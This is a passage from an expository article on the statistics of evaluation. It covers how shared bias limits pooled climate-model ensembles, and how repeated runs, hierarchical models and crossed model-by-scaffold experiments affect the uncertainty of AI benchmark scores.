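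Analysts who cannot repeat the readings can instead estimate the measurement error from an outside calibration. When Auger-Méthé and colleagues fixed the measurement error at its true value, the share of poor fits fell from 29.6% to 5.0%. This is a best case, because analysts working with real data have only an estimate of the error.

An informative prior lets the analyst use outside knowledge without treating it as exact. The wind model relied on one for its small-scale variation. Even a vague prior can't be neutral when the data determine only a sum. In the lake example, how the 5 is divided between real variation and error depends only on the prior.

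Analysts can check whether the data separate measurement error from real change. If the estimated distribution of a parameter looks much like its prior, the data have added little information about it. A more formal check, data cloning, fits the statistical model to several copies of the same data. As the number of copies grows, the uncertainty about a parameter shrinks to zero if the parameter is identifiable but levels off above zero if it is not. Simulating data with known parameters and trying to recover them is slower, but it also detects practical failures like those in the polar bear study.

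### Climate models that share faults

Even a large number of climate models may not provide real replicates. Research centres run their own climate models through the same experiments, and researchers pool the results, often giving every climate model equal weight. Nobody can yet check a projection for 2100 against measurements, so the value of the pooled estimate depends on how the climate models relate to the truth.

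Knutti and colleagues (2010), in *Challenges in Combining Projections from Multiple Climate Models*, discuss two interpretations. In the first, the climate models scatter around the truth T, so the projection of climate model i is

X_i = T + e_i

If the errors e_i are independent with variance 1, the average of k climate models has an error variance of 1/k. With enough models, the average would then predict the future climate as precisely as anyone wanted.

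In the second, the truth is exchangeable with the climate models, as if the real climate were one more draw from the same population. The truth and the projections all scatter around a common centre M:

X_i = M + e_i and T = M + e_0

Adding climate models brings the average closer to M, but the truth still differs from M by e_0.

The two assumptions lead to very different predictions for past climate. If 19 climate models scatter around the truth with independent, symmetric errors, the truth falls outside their range only when all 19 are wrong in the same direction, which happens about once in 262,000 cases. If the truth is instead exchangeable with the models, it is equally likely to have any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it falls outside their range one time in ten.

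Knutti and colleagues averaged progressively more climate models and compared each average with the observed present-day climate. The error fell as they added climate models, but more slowly than it would have if the models' errors were independent, and it levelled off well above zero. This is strong evidence against the first interpretation. Pooling still helped, since the average generally matched the observations better than any single climate model did.

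A shared bias would explain both findings. Suppose every climate model has the same bias b as well as its own error:

X_i = T + b + e_i

If b and each e_i are independent with variance 1, the average of k climate models has error variance

Var(b) + Var(e_i)/k = 1 + 1/k

| Number of climate models | Error variance if there were no shared bias | Actual error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
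| 20 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

Pooling climate models removes at most half of a single model's error variance, and the variance never falls below 1. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the first few models. The exchangeable interpretation gives the same formula, because the difference between M and the truth then acts as the shared bias.

The projections alone cannot reveal the shared error b. Any two climate models differ by e_i − e_j, so their spread reflects only the individual errors. An analyst who assumes independence and sees a variance of 1 across 20 climate models would report an error variance of 0.05 for their mean. The resulting 95% interval would contain the truth only about a third of the time. Close agreement among climate models is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

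Rougier, Goldstein and House (2013), in *Second-Order Exchangeability Analysis for Multimodel Ensembles*, take a more general approach. They treat the climate models as exchangeable and assume only that the real climate has the same relationship to each of them. In the simplest case, T = M + U, where T is the truth, M is the centre of the climate models, and U is the gap between them. If U is always zero, the climate models scatter around the truth. If U varies as much as individual models vary around M, the truth is exchangeable with the models. U can also vary more than that, which is plausible if climate models resemble each other more than they resemble the real climate.

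### Shared ancestry

Climate models can be expected to resemble each other. Climate scientists learn from the same literature, and their global models have mostly been too coarse to simulate individual clouds, so they rely on similar approximations. Many models also share computer code. Norway's NorESM was developed from an American climate model, and Australia's ACCESS combined a British atmosphere model with an American ocean model. AI models can be related in similar ways, for instance when one is trained on another's outputs.

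Shared code also means that some climate models are closer relatives than others, so they are not all exchangeable. Suppose ten climate models come from five families, and each family has an independent fault with variance 1 that all its members share. Six of the ten belong to one family and the other four are the only members of theirs. Ignoring every other source of error, the plain average has an error variance of

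0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40

Averaging within each family and then across the five families reduces this to 0.20. An analyst who counted ten independent climate models would report 0.10. Grouping by family helps with faults that differ between families, but not with a bias that all five share.

### The discrepancy term

The usual way to allow for such a bias is to include it in the statistical model. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, did this for a single simulator, a program that imitates a physical process. They wrote an observation under conditions x as

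z(x) = ρη(x, θ) + δ(x) + e

Here η(x, θ) is the simulator's output with its adjustable parameters set to θ, ρ is a scaling factor (unrelated to the ρ in the ecological example), and e is the measurement error. The new term, δ(x), is the discrepancy that would remain between the scaled output and reality even with the best possible θ. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave δ a prior under which similar conditions have similar discrepancies.

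Without δ, an analyst would choose the θ that made the faulty simulator fit best. More data would make the estimate look more certain, even if it was converging on the wrong value.

Including δ makes the stated uncertainty more realistic but creates another identifiability problem. Suppose a simulator's output is θ times x, ρ is 1 and the observations follow 1.5x. Then θ = 1.5 with no discrepancy fits perfectly, and so does θ = 2 with a discrepancy of −0.5x. The data determine only the sum of the simulator output and the discrepancy, which is enough for predictions under conditions like those already observed. To learn θ, the analyst needs outside knowledge of the discrepancy, for instance that the simulator is nearly exact when x is small.

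For a collection of climate models, U has the same role as the discrepancy. Giving U a variance of 1 in the earlier example produces the correct error variance of 1 + 1/k, but it doesn't make the average more accurate. To reduce the error, researchers need evidence about the bias, and the obvious source is the climate record.

How much the past record helps correct a projection depends on how strongly past bias carries over to the future. Suppose the average of many climate models was 0.8 degrees too warm for a past period, and the past and future biases each have variance 1 and are correlated with coefficient r. The best correction subtracts 0.8r from the projection, which leaves an error variance of 1 − r². If r is 0.9, the correction is 0.72 degrees and the variance falls to 0.19, but if r is 0.3, the correction is 0.24 degrees and the variance is still 0.91.

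Knutti and colleagues found that a climate model's skill at simulating the present-day climate was only weakly related to how much change it projected, which suggests that r may be low. They were also concerned that scientists use the same observations to develop, evaluate and weight climate models. A good match with the past may partly reflect adjustments made to achieve it, and those adjustments might not improve a projection for 2100.

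## Repeated runs on question benchmarks

A model's answers to the same question can vary from run to run. An evaluator can measure this variation cheaply by asking each question ten times under one set-up and counting the correct answers. From these counts, the evaluator can work out how much of the variation in a score is due to chance and how much comes from some questions being harder than others.

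Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report numbered AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish two quantities that both go by the name of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions that could have been in it. If p_j is a model's chance of answering question j correctly, and the benchmark has n questions, then

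benchmark accuracy = (p_1 + … + p_n) / n

generalized accuracy = the average of p over the whole population of questions

The share of correct answers estimates both, but with different errors. Let B be the variance of p_j between questions, and let W be the average of p_j(1 − p_j), which is the variance between runs of the same question. With r runs per question, the error variances are

W / (nr) for benchmark accuracy

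B / n + W / (nr) for generalized accuracy

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the second formula for questions that are independent draws from the population. Suppose a model averages 70% on 200 questions, with B = 0.15 and W = 0.06. The standard errors, in percentage points, are then:

| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
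|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 2.7 |

More runs can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as the evaluator wants, but they soon stop improving the estimate of generalized accuracy because the model has still been tested on only 200 questions.

A common mistake is to count every run as a new question. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and got a standard error of 0.073 for generalized accuracy. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave 0.025, which would be about right for 400 different tasks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues recommend the pooled formula in one section and the correct one in another. The pooled formula, which treats runs as independent, gives standard errors that are too small for generalized accuracy and too large for benchmark accuracy.

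In simulations for *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), 95% intervals contained the true score 17% of the time when they accounted only for variation between runs, and 95% of the time when they accounted for every level of the data.

Comparisons between models are easier when both answer the same questions, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores and much of the error cancels in the difference. If two models like the one in the table each get ten runs per question, and their values of p_j have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 1.9 points, compared with 3.9 points on separate sets of questions.

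### NIST's mixed model

Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). They analysed the results with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, a model of this kind for run r of question j by AI model i is

Y_ijr ~ Bernoulli(p_ij)

ln(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = a_i − d_j

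d_j ~ Normal(0, σ²)

The first line is the measurement level, which treats each run as a coin toss that comes up correct with probability p_ij. The other two lines are the process level, where a_i is the AI model's ability and d_j is the question's difficulty. The left side of the second line is the log-odds, or logit. The model is "mixed" because it treats abilities as fixed and difficulties as random.

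Generalized accuracy is the average of p over the distribution of question difficulties. If a_i = 2 and σ = 2, the AI model correctly answers a question of average difficulty 88% of the time and a question one standard deviation harder 50% of the time. Its generalized accuracy is about 78%.

NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, compares 95% intervals for GPQA-Diamond. The simple method divides the standard deviation of the results by √n. For benchmark accuracy, its intervals are much wider than those from a method that uses the repeated runs correctly, because the simple formula includes the variation between questions. For generalized accuracy, the simple intervals are valid, but averaging repeated runs gives narrower ones, and the mixed model gives the narrowest. Some pairs of AI models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

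The mixed model's extra precision depends on extra assumptions, as NIST acknowledges. Testing 22 AI models gives good estimates of the questions' relative difficulty, but it cannot show whether GPQA-Diamond happens to contain harder questions than the wider population it samples, because all 22 models answered the same questions. If a normal distribution describes the question difficulties poorly, the mixed model's narrower intervals may be too narrow.

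The analysis estimated that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 AI models. The estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels assigned by the question writers. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for AI models and for people, or that the labels may be wrong even for people.

### The same score with different variances

When answers are either right or wrong, the average score fixes the total variance. If the average is μ,

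B + W = μ(1 − μ)

With one run per question, the split between B and W is therefore not identifiable. Two runs per question are enough to estimate it. The two runs on question j disagree with probability 2p_j(1 − p_j), so the share of questions on which the runs disagree estimates 2W. In the example with W = 0.06, they would disagree on about 12% of the questions.

Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard are "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which consists of questions about whether arguments are logically valid. A subset of the AI models averaged roughly 83% on both, but NIST found that the penguin results varied less between runs of the same question and more between questions than the "Formal Fallacies" results did.

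For a single AI model with 83% accuracy, the total variance is 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.14 on either task. A larger share of that variance lies between questions for Penguins in a Table than for the other task, so extra runs on Penguins in a Table would do less to improve an estimate of generalized accuracy.

Mustahsan and colleagues summarise the split as the intraclass correlation, B / (B + W). They ran two search-equipped models 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools and several steps of reasoning. On its hardest level, GPT-4o scored 6.6% with a correlation of 0.30, and GPT-5 scored 44.2% with a correlation of 0.63. They interpret the higher correlation as better consistency.

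That reading is doubtful. The total variance is about 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.25 for GPT-5, so the variance within questions is about 0.04 and 0.09, respectively. GPT-5's results on a given question therefore varied more from run to run than those of GPT-4o, whose consistent results were mostly failures. GPT-5's correlation is higher because the variance between questions increased proportionally more than the variance within them.

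The split between B and W is more useful for planning. If B is five times W and the budget is 400 runs, Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 questions with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 runs each. By the same formula, 400 questions with one run each would lower the standard error further, but the evaluator could not estimate B and W separately. Two runs on each of 200 questions would be a reasonable compromise.

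### HiBayES

Many evaluations have more levels than questions and runs. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a Bayesian method and software from the UK AI Security Institute for such data. One of their statistical models divides each AI model's performance into domains, such as coding, and divides each domain into subdomains:

correct answers in a subdomain ~ Binomial(n, p)

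logit(p) = subdomain level

subdomain level = domain level + σ₁z₁

domain level = model level + σ₂z₂

model level = μ + σ₃z₃

Each z is drawn from a standard normal distribution, so the value at each level is the value at the level above plus a random deviation. The scales of these deviations, σ₁ to σ₃, have their own priors. The model partially pools results at several levels, so a low score in one coding subdomain slightly lowers the estimate for the other.

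In their worked example, Luettgau and colleagues compared two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on two coding and two reading benchmarks, using one answer per question. On DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science programming problems, the 95% interval was 34–40% for Claude and 47–53% for GPT-4o. On BoolQ, which has 3,270 yes-or-no questions, the intervals were 75–78% and 80–83%. Ordinary t-tests also favoured GPT-4o on both. With this many questions, the hierarchical model adds little to a comparison on a single benchmark.

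The method's advantage should be greater with little data, and Luettgau and colleagues say it gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. But this stability depends heavily on the priors. In the example, the prior for each σ is the positive half of a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Near 50% accuracy, a deviation of 0.1 in log-odds is only 2.5 percentage points, but Claude scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a difference of 1.8 in log-odds. Twenty answers are too few to override such a prior, although thousands can.

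Suppose a subdomain has 20 answers, about half of them correct. Their error variance on the log-odds scale is 1 / (20 × 0.25) = 0.2. If σ₁ is 0.1, the weight on the subdomain's own data is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.2) = 0.05

If a narrow prior gives a subdomain's 20 answers 5% of the weight in its estimate, the other 95% goes to the domain level. The estimate will be stable but will contain almost no information about that subdomain. A wider prior gives the 20 answers more weight and makes the estimate noisier. Which prior is better depends on how much subdomains usually differ, and an evaluator would have to learn that from other benchmarks.

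Luettgau and colleagues treat two models' performance as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, a rule that also works poorly for small samples. Suppose one model's interval is 57–63% and another's, from a handful of questions, is 30–80%. The two models would count as equal under this rule, although the second could be 25 points worse. An evaluator who wants to show equivalence should calculate an interval for the difference and check that it excludes every gap large enough to matter.

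### Tasks that a model always passes or always fails

Luettgau and colleagues also analysed 11,650 runs on GAIA's 165 tasks, with ten repeats per task for several AI models at different levels of reasoning effort. In most cases the runs on a task either all passed or all failed. A beta-binomial model can account for this pattern because it gives each task its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution that can be concentrated near 0 and 1.

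With ten runs per task and the same 50% chance of success on every task, all ten runs would pass or all ten would fail on only 0.2% of tasks. If the chance instead varied across tasks following a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5, the average would still be 50%, but this would happen on 35% of tasks.

The beta-binomial version fitted the GAIA results better than the binomial one. In its estimates, more reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and helped o1 on easy and medium tasks, but had no clear effect for o1 on hard ones. Buran and Čadek found the same improvement in fit on a mathematics competition and a tool-use benchmark in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*. Allowing for the extra variation hardly changed their rankings, but the standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for AI systems searching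 for known security flaws.

These statistical models already include ability and difficulty, so the extra variation must have another source. One AI model may have learned the answer to a question that most equally able models get wrong. Or the runs may not be independent, for example because a website was down during all ten. A single batch cannot distinguish these explanations because its runs share the same conditions. Repeating the batch on another day would help to separate them.

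### How the methods compare

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, an ICML 2026 paper, compares simple confidence intervals, two kinds of bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models. A bootstrap redraws the data at random many times and measures how much the score changes. An item-level bootstrap ignores the grouping in the data, while a cluster bootstrap redraws whole groups, such as a question with all its runs, and so avoids counting repeats as new questions.

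The simple intervals and the item-level bootstrap gave biased estimates that could produce false differences between models. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On the agentic benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

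This stability favours hierarchical models when runs are expensive, but a stable estimate can still be inaccurate. An estimate that did not depend on the data would be perfectly stable, and a tight prior makes an estimate depend less on the data. A stronger test would fit each method to a few runs and check its estimates against many more.

In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) used a hierarchical model to estimate the chance that a model answers a question correctly every time in a long series of attempts. They had 80 recorded runs per question and fitted a beta model, or a mixture of several, to a small number of them. With ten runs, the direct method's estimate of the chance of 60 successes in a row was off by 12.0 points on average, and the hierarchical method's was off by 4.9. The direct method needed about 30 runs to do as well.

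The direct method does badly because it estimates a 100% chance of success from any perfect record. A model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly gets it right ten times out of ten in 35% of cases. The direct estimate for 60 successes in a row is then 100%, when the true figure is about 0.2%. The hierarchical model uses results on the other questions to estimate how many perfect records are due to luck. But once the evaluator had as many runs as the series being predicted, a direct estimator that counts successes across subsets of the observed runs was more accurate than the hierarchical model in all six comparisons.

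### Questions that nobody drew at random

Generalized accuracy requires a population of questions, but benchmark builders seldom sample from one. Instead, they write questions, collect them from exams or keep the ones that current models fail. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmark articles. In that review, 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, and only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

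Milletarì and Kundu state that random sampling is an assumption of their framework rather than a fact about benchmarks, and that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of questions. For example, a model that scores 90% on physics and 60% on chemistry will average 75% on a benchmark that is half chemistry and 84% on one that is a fifth chemistry. Both averages are correct, but they describe different populations of questions, and the runs provide no basis for preferring either.

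Questions can also resemble each other. If 200 questions come in groups of five, and the success probabilities within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the set carries about as much information on the variation between questions as 91 independent questions (200 / 2.2). In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray use a language model's numerical representations of the questions to find such groups, then include them in a hierarchical model. This can correct the width of the interval, but not bias in how the benchmark's builders chose the questions.

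An evaluator who doubts the sampling assumption can instead report benchmark accuracy, which doesn't require a population of questions but applies only to those in the benchmark. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that benchmarks rarely give good estimates of performance even on related real-world tasks. If so, a narrow interval for generalized accuracy precisely estimates a quantity that few people need to know.

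### Repeats leave the set-up untouched

Every run in these designs shares a scaffold, a prompt and a scoring rule, so repetition cannot average out their effects on the score. In the earlier invented example, the scaffold effect and the interaction had a combined variance of 20, or a typical error of about 4.5 points in a model's estimated ability. A hundred runs on each of 200 questions can reduce the standard error of benchmark accuracy to 0.2 points, but they don't reduce that 4.5-point error. Someone who pools published scores by their stated precision would then give this score far too much weight.

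The same statistical methods can measure the effect of a setting if the evaluator varies it. Tironi and colleagues treated prompts, rather than questions, as the units and estimated the distribution of a model's scores across different wordings. With 300 answers spread over the prompts and questions of MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, their estimate of that distribution was off by 3.7 points on average, versus 8.5 for a comparable method. They varied only the prompts, so their results don't show how scaffolds affect scores. Estimating scaffold effects requires running the same models under several scaffolds.

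## Experiments that run the same models under several scaffolds

To measure scaffold effects, researchers can use a crossed design, in which every model runs under every scaffold on the same tasks. The expected score of model m under scaffold s is then

score = μ + a_m + b_s + c_ms

where μ is the overall average, a_m is the model's effect, b_s is the scaffold's effect and c_ms is their interaction. If each model runs only in a scaffold of its own, the data contain nothing but the sum of these terms. In a crossed design, subtracting a model's scores under two scaffolds cancels a_m. Comparing that difference with another model's difference also cancels the scaffold effects and leaves only the interaction.

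In Starace's experiment on GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.4% on 86 questions of medium difficulty under a simple scaffold called ReAct and 86.0% under one that plans before it acts. GPT-5.5 scored 76.4% and 82.2%. The planning scaffold added 16.7 points for Gemini and 5.8 for GPT-5.5, an interaction between model and scaffold of 10.9 points. If each model had run under only one scaffold, Gemini would have led by 9.7 points with the planning scaffold against GPT-5.5 with ReAct, and GPT-5.5 would have led by 12.8 points with the scaffolds swapped.

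Testing scaffolds on the same questions makes comparisons between them more precise, as it does for comparisons between models. The difference between Gemini's two scores has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, which would have been about 11 if the two sets of questions had been separate.

### Three scaffolds, five models

Starace preregistered the experiment, publishing the predictions and the analysis plan before collecting the data. In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools until it has an answer. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model plans, carries out the plan, and judges whether the answer is good enough. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a plan without using tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt.

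The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three Claude models, of which Haiku 4.5 is the weakest and Opus 4.7 the strongest. Each of the 15 model-scaffold combinations made three attempts at each of 139 GAIA questions, 53 from Level 1 (the easiest) and 86 from Level 2. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error. The plan was to run the models with reasoning on, but Starace ran them all with it off because its cost was unpredictable.

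These are the Level 2 scores in per cent, excluding runs interrupted by a software fault. The gap is a model's score under its best scaffold minus its score under its worst.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Level 2 gap | Level 1 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 | 13.4 |
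| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

A different model leads under each scaffold, although some of the leads are within the margin of error.

The gap between the best and worst scores overstates small effects because it can never be negative. Judging by the margins of error on GPT-5.5's scores, three equally good scaffolds would produce a gap of about 4 points by chance, so GPT-5.5's gaps of 3.8 and 5.8 points are weak evidence of any scaffold effect. The Level 2 gaps for the other four models are much too large to be chance.

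### The test for interaction

Starace's mixed model gives the chance p that a run succeeds on question j as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β + scaffold effect + model effect + λ × level + u_j

where u_j is a random effect for the question's difficulty. A fuller version adds a term for each combination of scaffold and model, which takes (3 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 8 extra parameters. The likelihood-ratio test doubles the difference between the two versions' log-likelihoods, which measure how well they fit:

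2 × (2611.75 − 2550.66) = 122.2

Without any interaction, this statistic would average 8 and exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time. The statistic is still 83.0 when the interrupted runs count as failures.

The test assumes that a system's three attempts at a question are independent after accounting for the question's difficulty. They probably aren't, since runs on a GAIA question tend to all pass or all fail. But even if three attempts gave only as much information as one, dividing the statistics by three would leave about 41 and 28, which is still strong evidence that scaffold effects differ between models.

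The evidence is weaker on which models depend most on their scaffold. Starace predicted that stronger models would show smaller gaps between scaffolds. On Level 1, the gaps for the Claude models fell as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points in the same order, and Starace rejects the prediction.

Starace suggests two possible reasons for the change between levels. A poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the tasks are hard, or Opus's scores may have had little room to vary on Level 1, where they were above 80% under every scaffold.

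The rejection of the prediction depends heavily on Opus. The prediction compared Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 with the two weaker Claude models, and the stronger group still has a smaller average Level 2 gap (17 points against 24). Opus's large gap depends on how Starace handled a software fault and on a difference in tools.

### A fault that affected only some combinations

Midway through the experiment, Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that the company's client software did not recognise. The code appeared when a model failed to fetch a web page, and it crashed the run. Starace patched the software before the third round of attempts. The patch stopped the crashes, but many runs still ended after a failed fetch.

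The fault ended 314 runs, 90% of those that did not finish. All of them used Claude models under one of the two planning scaffolds, probably because ReAct had a different tool for reading web pages. Under ReAct, Opus solved 144 of 258 Level 2 runs, or 55.8%. Under planner-actor-rater it solved 180, but the fault had ended another 43. Opus's gap depends on what would have happened in those 43 runs:

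| Assumption about the 43 runs | Planner-actor-rater score (%) | Lead over ReAct (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All would have failed | 69.8 | 14.0 |
| They would have succeeded as often as ReAct runs | 79.1 | 23.3 |
| They would have succeeded as often as the other runs | 83.7 | 27.9 |
| All would have succeeded | 86.4 | 30.6 |

Starace reports both the 14-point and the 28-point gap and prefers the larger one, which excludes the interrupted runs. Excluding them is right if the fault ended runs at random. In that case, the observed score is p × (1 − f), where p is the true success rate and f is the share of runs that the fault ended, or 83.7% × (1 − 0.167) = 69.8%. However, the fault tended to end runs long enough that the software was deleting earlier material. Those runs were probably on harder questions, so the true gap is likely somewhat below 28 points.

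Opus's first attempts had no interruptions of this kind, so an analysis of first attempts alone would avoid the problem. It would discard two-thirds of the runs but lose much less precision than that suggests, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

On Level 1, the fault had the opposite effect. Opus appeared to do best under ReAct, with a gap of 12.6 points, but excluding the interrupted runs reduced the gap to 2.9 points.

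More attempts would not have averaged out this error, because it affected particular combinations of model and scaffold. It therefore appears in the mixed model as an interaction. Switching Opus from ReAct to planner-then-executor multiplies its odds of success by about 1.1 if the interrupted runs count as failures, and by 3.6 if they are excluded.

Recording why each run ended reveals such faults, but the analyst still has to decide which endings count as failures. In 13 other runs, mostly with Haiku, the accumulated text became too long for the model to process. This is a real limitation of the system, and Starace counts those runs as failures in both analyses.

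A bug can also create an apparent scaffold effect where there is little or none. In a side test for *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras compared ready-made agent frameworks on multiple-choice questions and found a 48-point gap between two of them. The code that scored both frameworks searched each answer for a single capital letter. One framework produced long answers that often began with the word "I", which the code took for the chosen option. The bug harmed only that framework, and correcting it reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras found it by reading the raw answers, after a systematic check of alternative analyses had missed it.

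### A baseline with different tools

Starace planned to give every scaffold the same tools, but the ReAct scaffold kept its standard set, which had a web browser, while the planning scaffolds had web search and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effects of the working loop and the tools. ReAct runs averaged 22 tool calls on Level 2, compared with 6 for planner-then-executor, and some of that difference may come from navigating pages in a browser.

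The tools could also explain why planner-actor-rater clearly beat ReAct on Level 2 only for the Claude models. Web search used each provider's own search service where one existed, so Anthropic's service may have contributed to the difference.

The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and Starace calls the comparison between them the clean one. On Level 2, planner-actor-rater scored 26 points higher than planner-then-executor with Haiku, 3 higher with Sonnet and 1 higher with Opus, but 11 lower with Gemini and 4 lower with GPT-5.5. Only the Haiku and Gemini differences are clearly larger than chance would produce.

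The interaction therefore remains, since the scaffold that is much better for Haiku is worse for Gemini. Opus's 28-point gap no longer holds, and the weakest model now depends most on its scaffold, as Starace predicted. Haiku's gap on Level 1 is also 25 points, which confirms another prediction, that at least one model would have a gap of 10 points or more there.

### Scaffolds and safety benchmarks

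Gringras found much smaller average effects on safety benchmarks. The study tested each of six models on four benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) and whether models refuse the right requests. Each model answered directly and under three scaffolds. One was a version of ReAct, and another had a second copy of the model criticise the answer. The third, map-reduce, split a question into parts, answered them separately and combined the results.

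This produced 62,808 records, of which Gringras analysed 60,112. Of the 2,696 excluded records, 2,000 were answers labelled as Gemini 3 Pro's that came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when answering directly, 75.1% under ReAct and 75.0% with a critic. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences within 2 points as negligible, and both scaffolds met that standard. Map-reduce lowered the rate to 68.6%.

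Much of that drop appears to come from the question format. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually lost the answer options when it split a question. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. Four of the five models tested regained 40% to 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth, Llama 4, regained nothing.

In a separate test, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. With the open-ended versions, the models scored about 20 points higher on sycophancy and 5 points higher on bias, but 9 points lower on MMLU. Part of these differences may come from scoring, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and another AI model judged the open-ended ones.

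Within each format, the scaffold made almost no difference. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without it. On open-ended questions, they gave 837 with it and 843 without. But the scaffold was mild. It sent the full question to three copies of the model and combined their answers, so the result doesn't show that map-reduce would be harmless if it kept the answer options.

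The averages also hide large interactions between model and scaffold. On the same questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score for resisting sycophancy by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average change across the five models with sycophancy data was only 0.4 points, so using it to correct map-reduce scores would leave almost all of the error for both models.

### An interval from 0 to 0.88

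The study's estimated generalizability coefficient is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. This is roughly the correlation to expect between the models' average scores in this study and their average scores on a new set of four scaffolds and four benchmarks. The interval is so wide that the study's ranking of the models could tell us nothing about their ranking on the new set or could largely match it.

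Gringras concludes that the data do not support using a single composite safety score to decide whether to deploy a model. This is fair, since there is no good evidence that such a score is reliable. The data do not show that composite scores are unreliable either, because the interval also includes high values. The figure of 0.251 is a poor guide on its own because it rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and was 0 before Gringras removed the faulty records.

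The interval is wide despite the 60,000 answers because the coefficient depends on how much models differ, and only five models had complete data. Even if every model's average were known exactly, a variance estimated from five normally distributed values would have a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 8 times the estimate. More answers from the same five models would hardly narrow the interval. Gringras projects that eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise the coefficient to 0.51, but the projection relies on the same five models.

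Nor is the low estimate mainly evidence about scaffolds. Most of the random variance comes from models ranking differently on different benchmarks.

### Scientific tasks in Corral

Another crossed experiment found that scaffolds made very little difference. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B under two scaffolds. Using their own evaluation software, Corral, they collected more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. In one domain, the model identifies unknown ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents. In another, it works out the layout of a hidden circuit from resistance measurements.

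The team gave each model separate quiz questions to estimate its knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain. They then predicted success on the tasks from these estimates, the domain, the scope of the task, the scaffold and the amount of detail in the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the domain and scope for 30.1%. The scaffold accounted for 1.5% and the tool descriptions for 0.1%.

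The 41.4% comes from an ability that varies by domain as well as by model, so the team is not quite right to describe it as the effect of the model. Still, in nearly every domain, the raw scores differed more between models than between scaffolds.

However, the 1.5% comes from comparing two similar scaffolds. One was ReAct, and the other had the model call tools in a structured format. Both had the same tools and otherwise ran the same way. The statistical model also assumes that a scaffold has the same effect on every model, so a scaffold that helped one model and hurt another could appear to make no difference.

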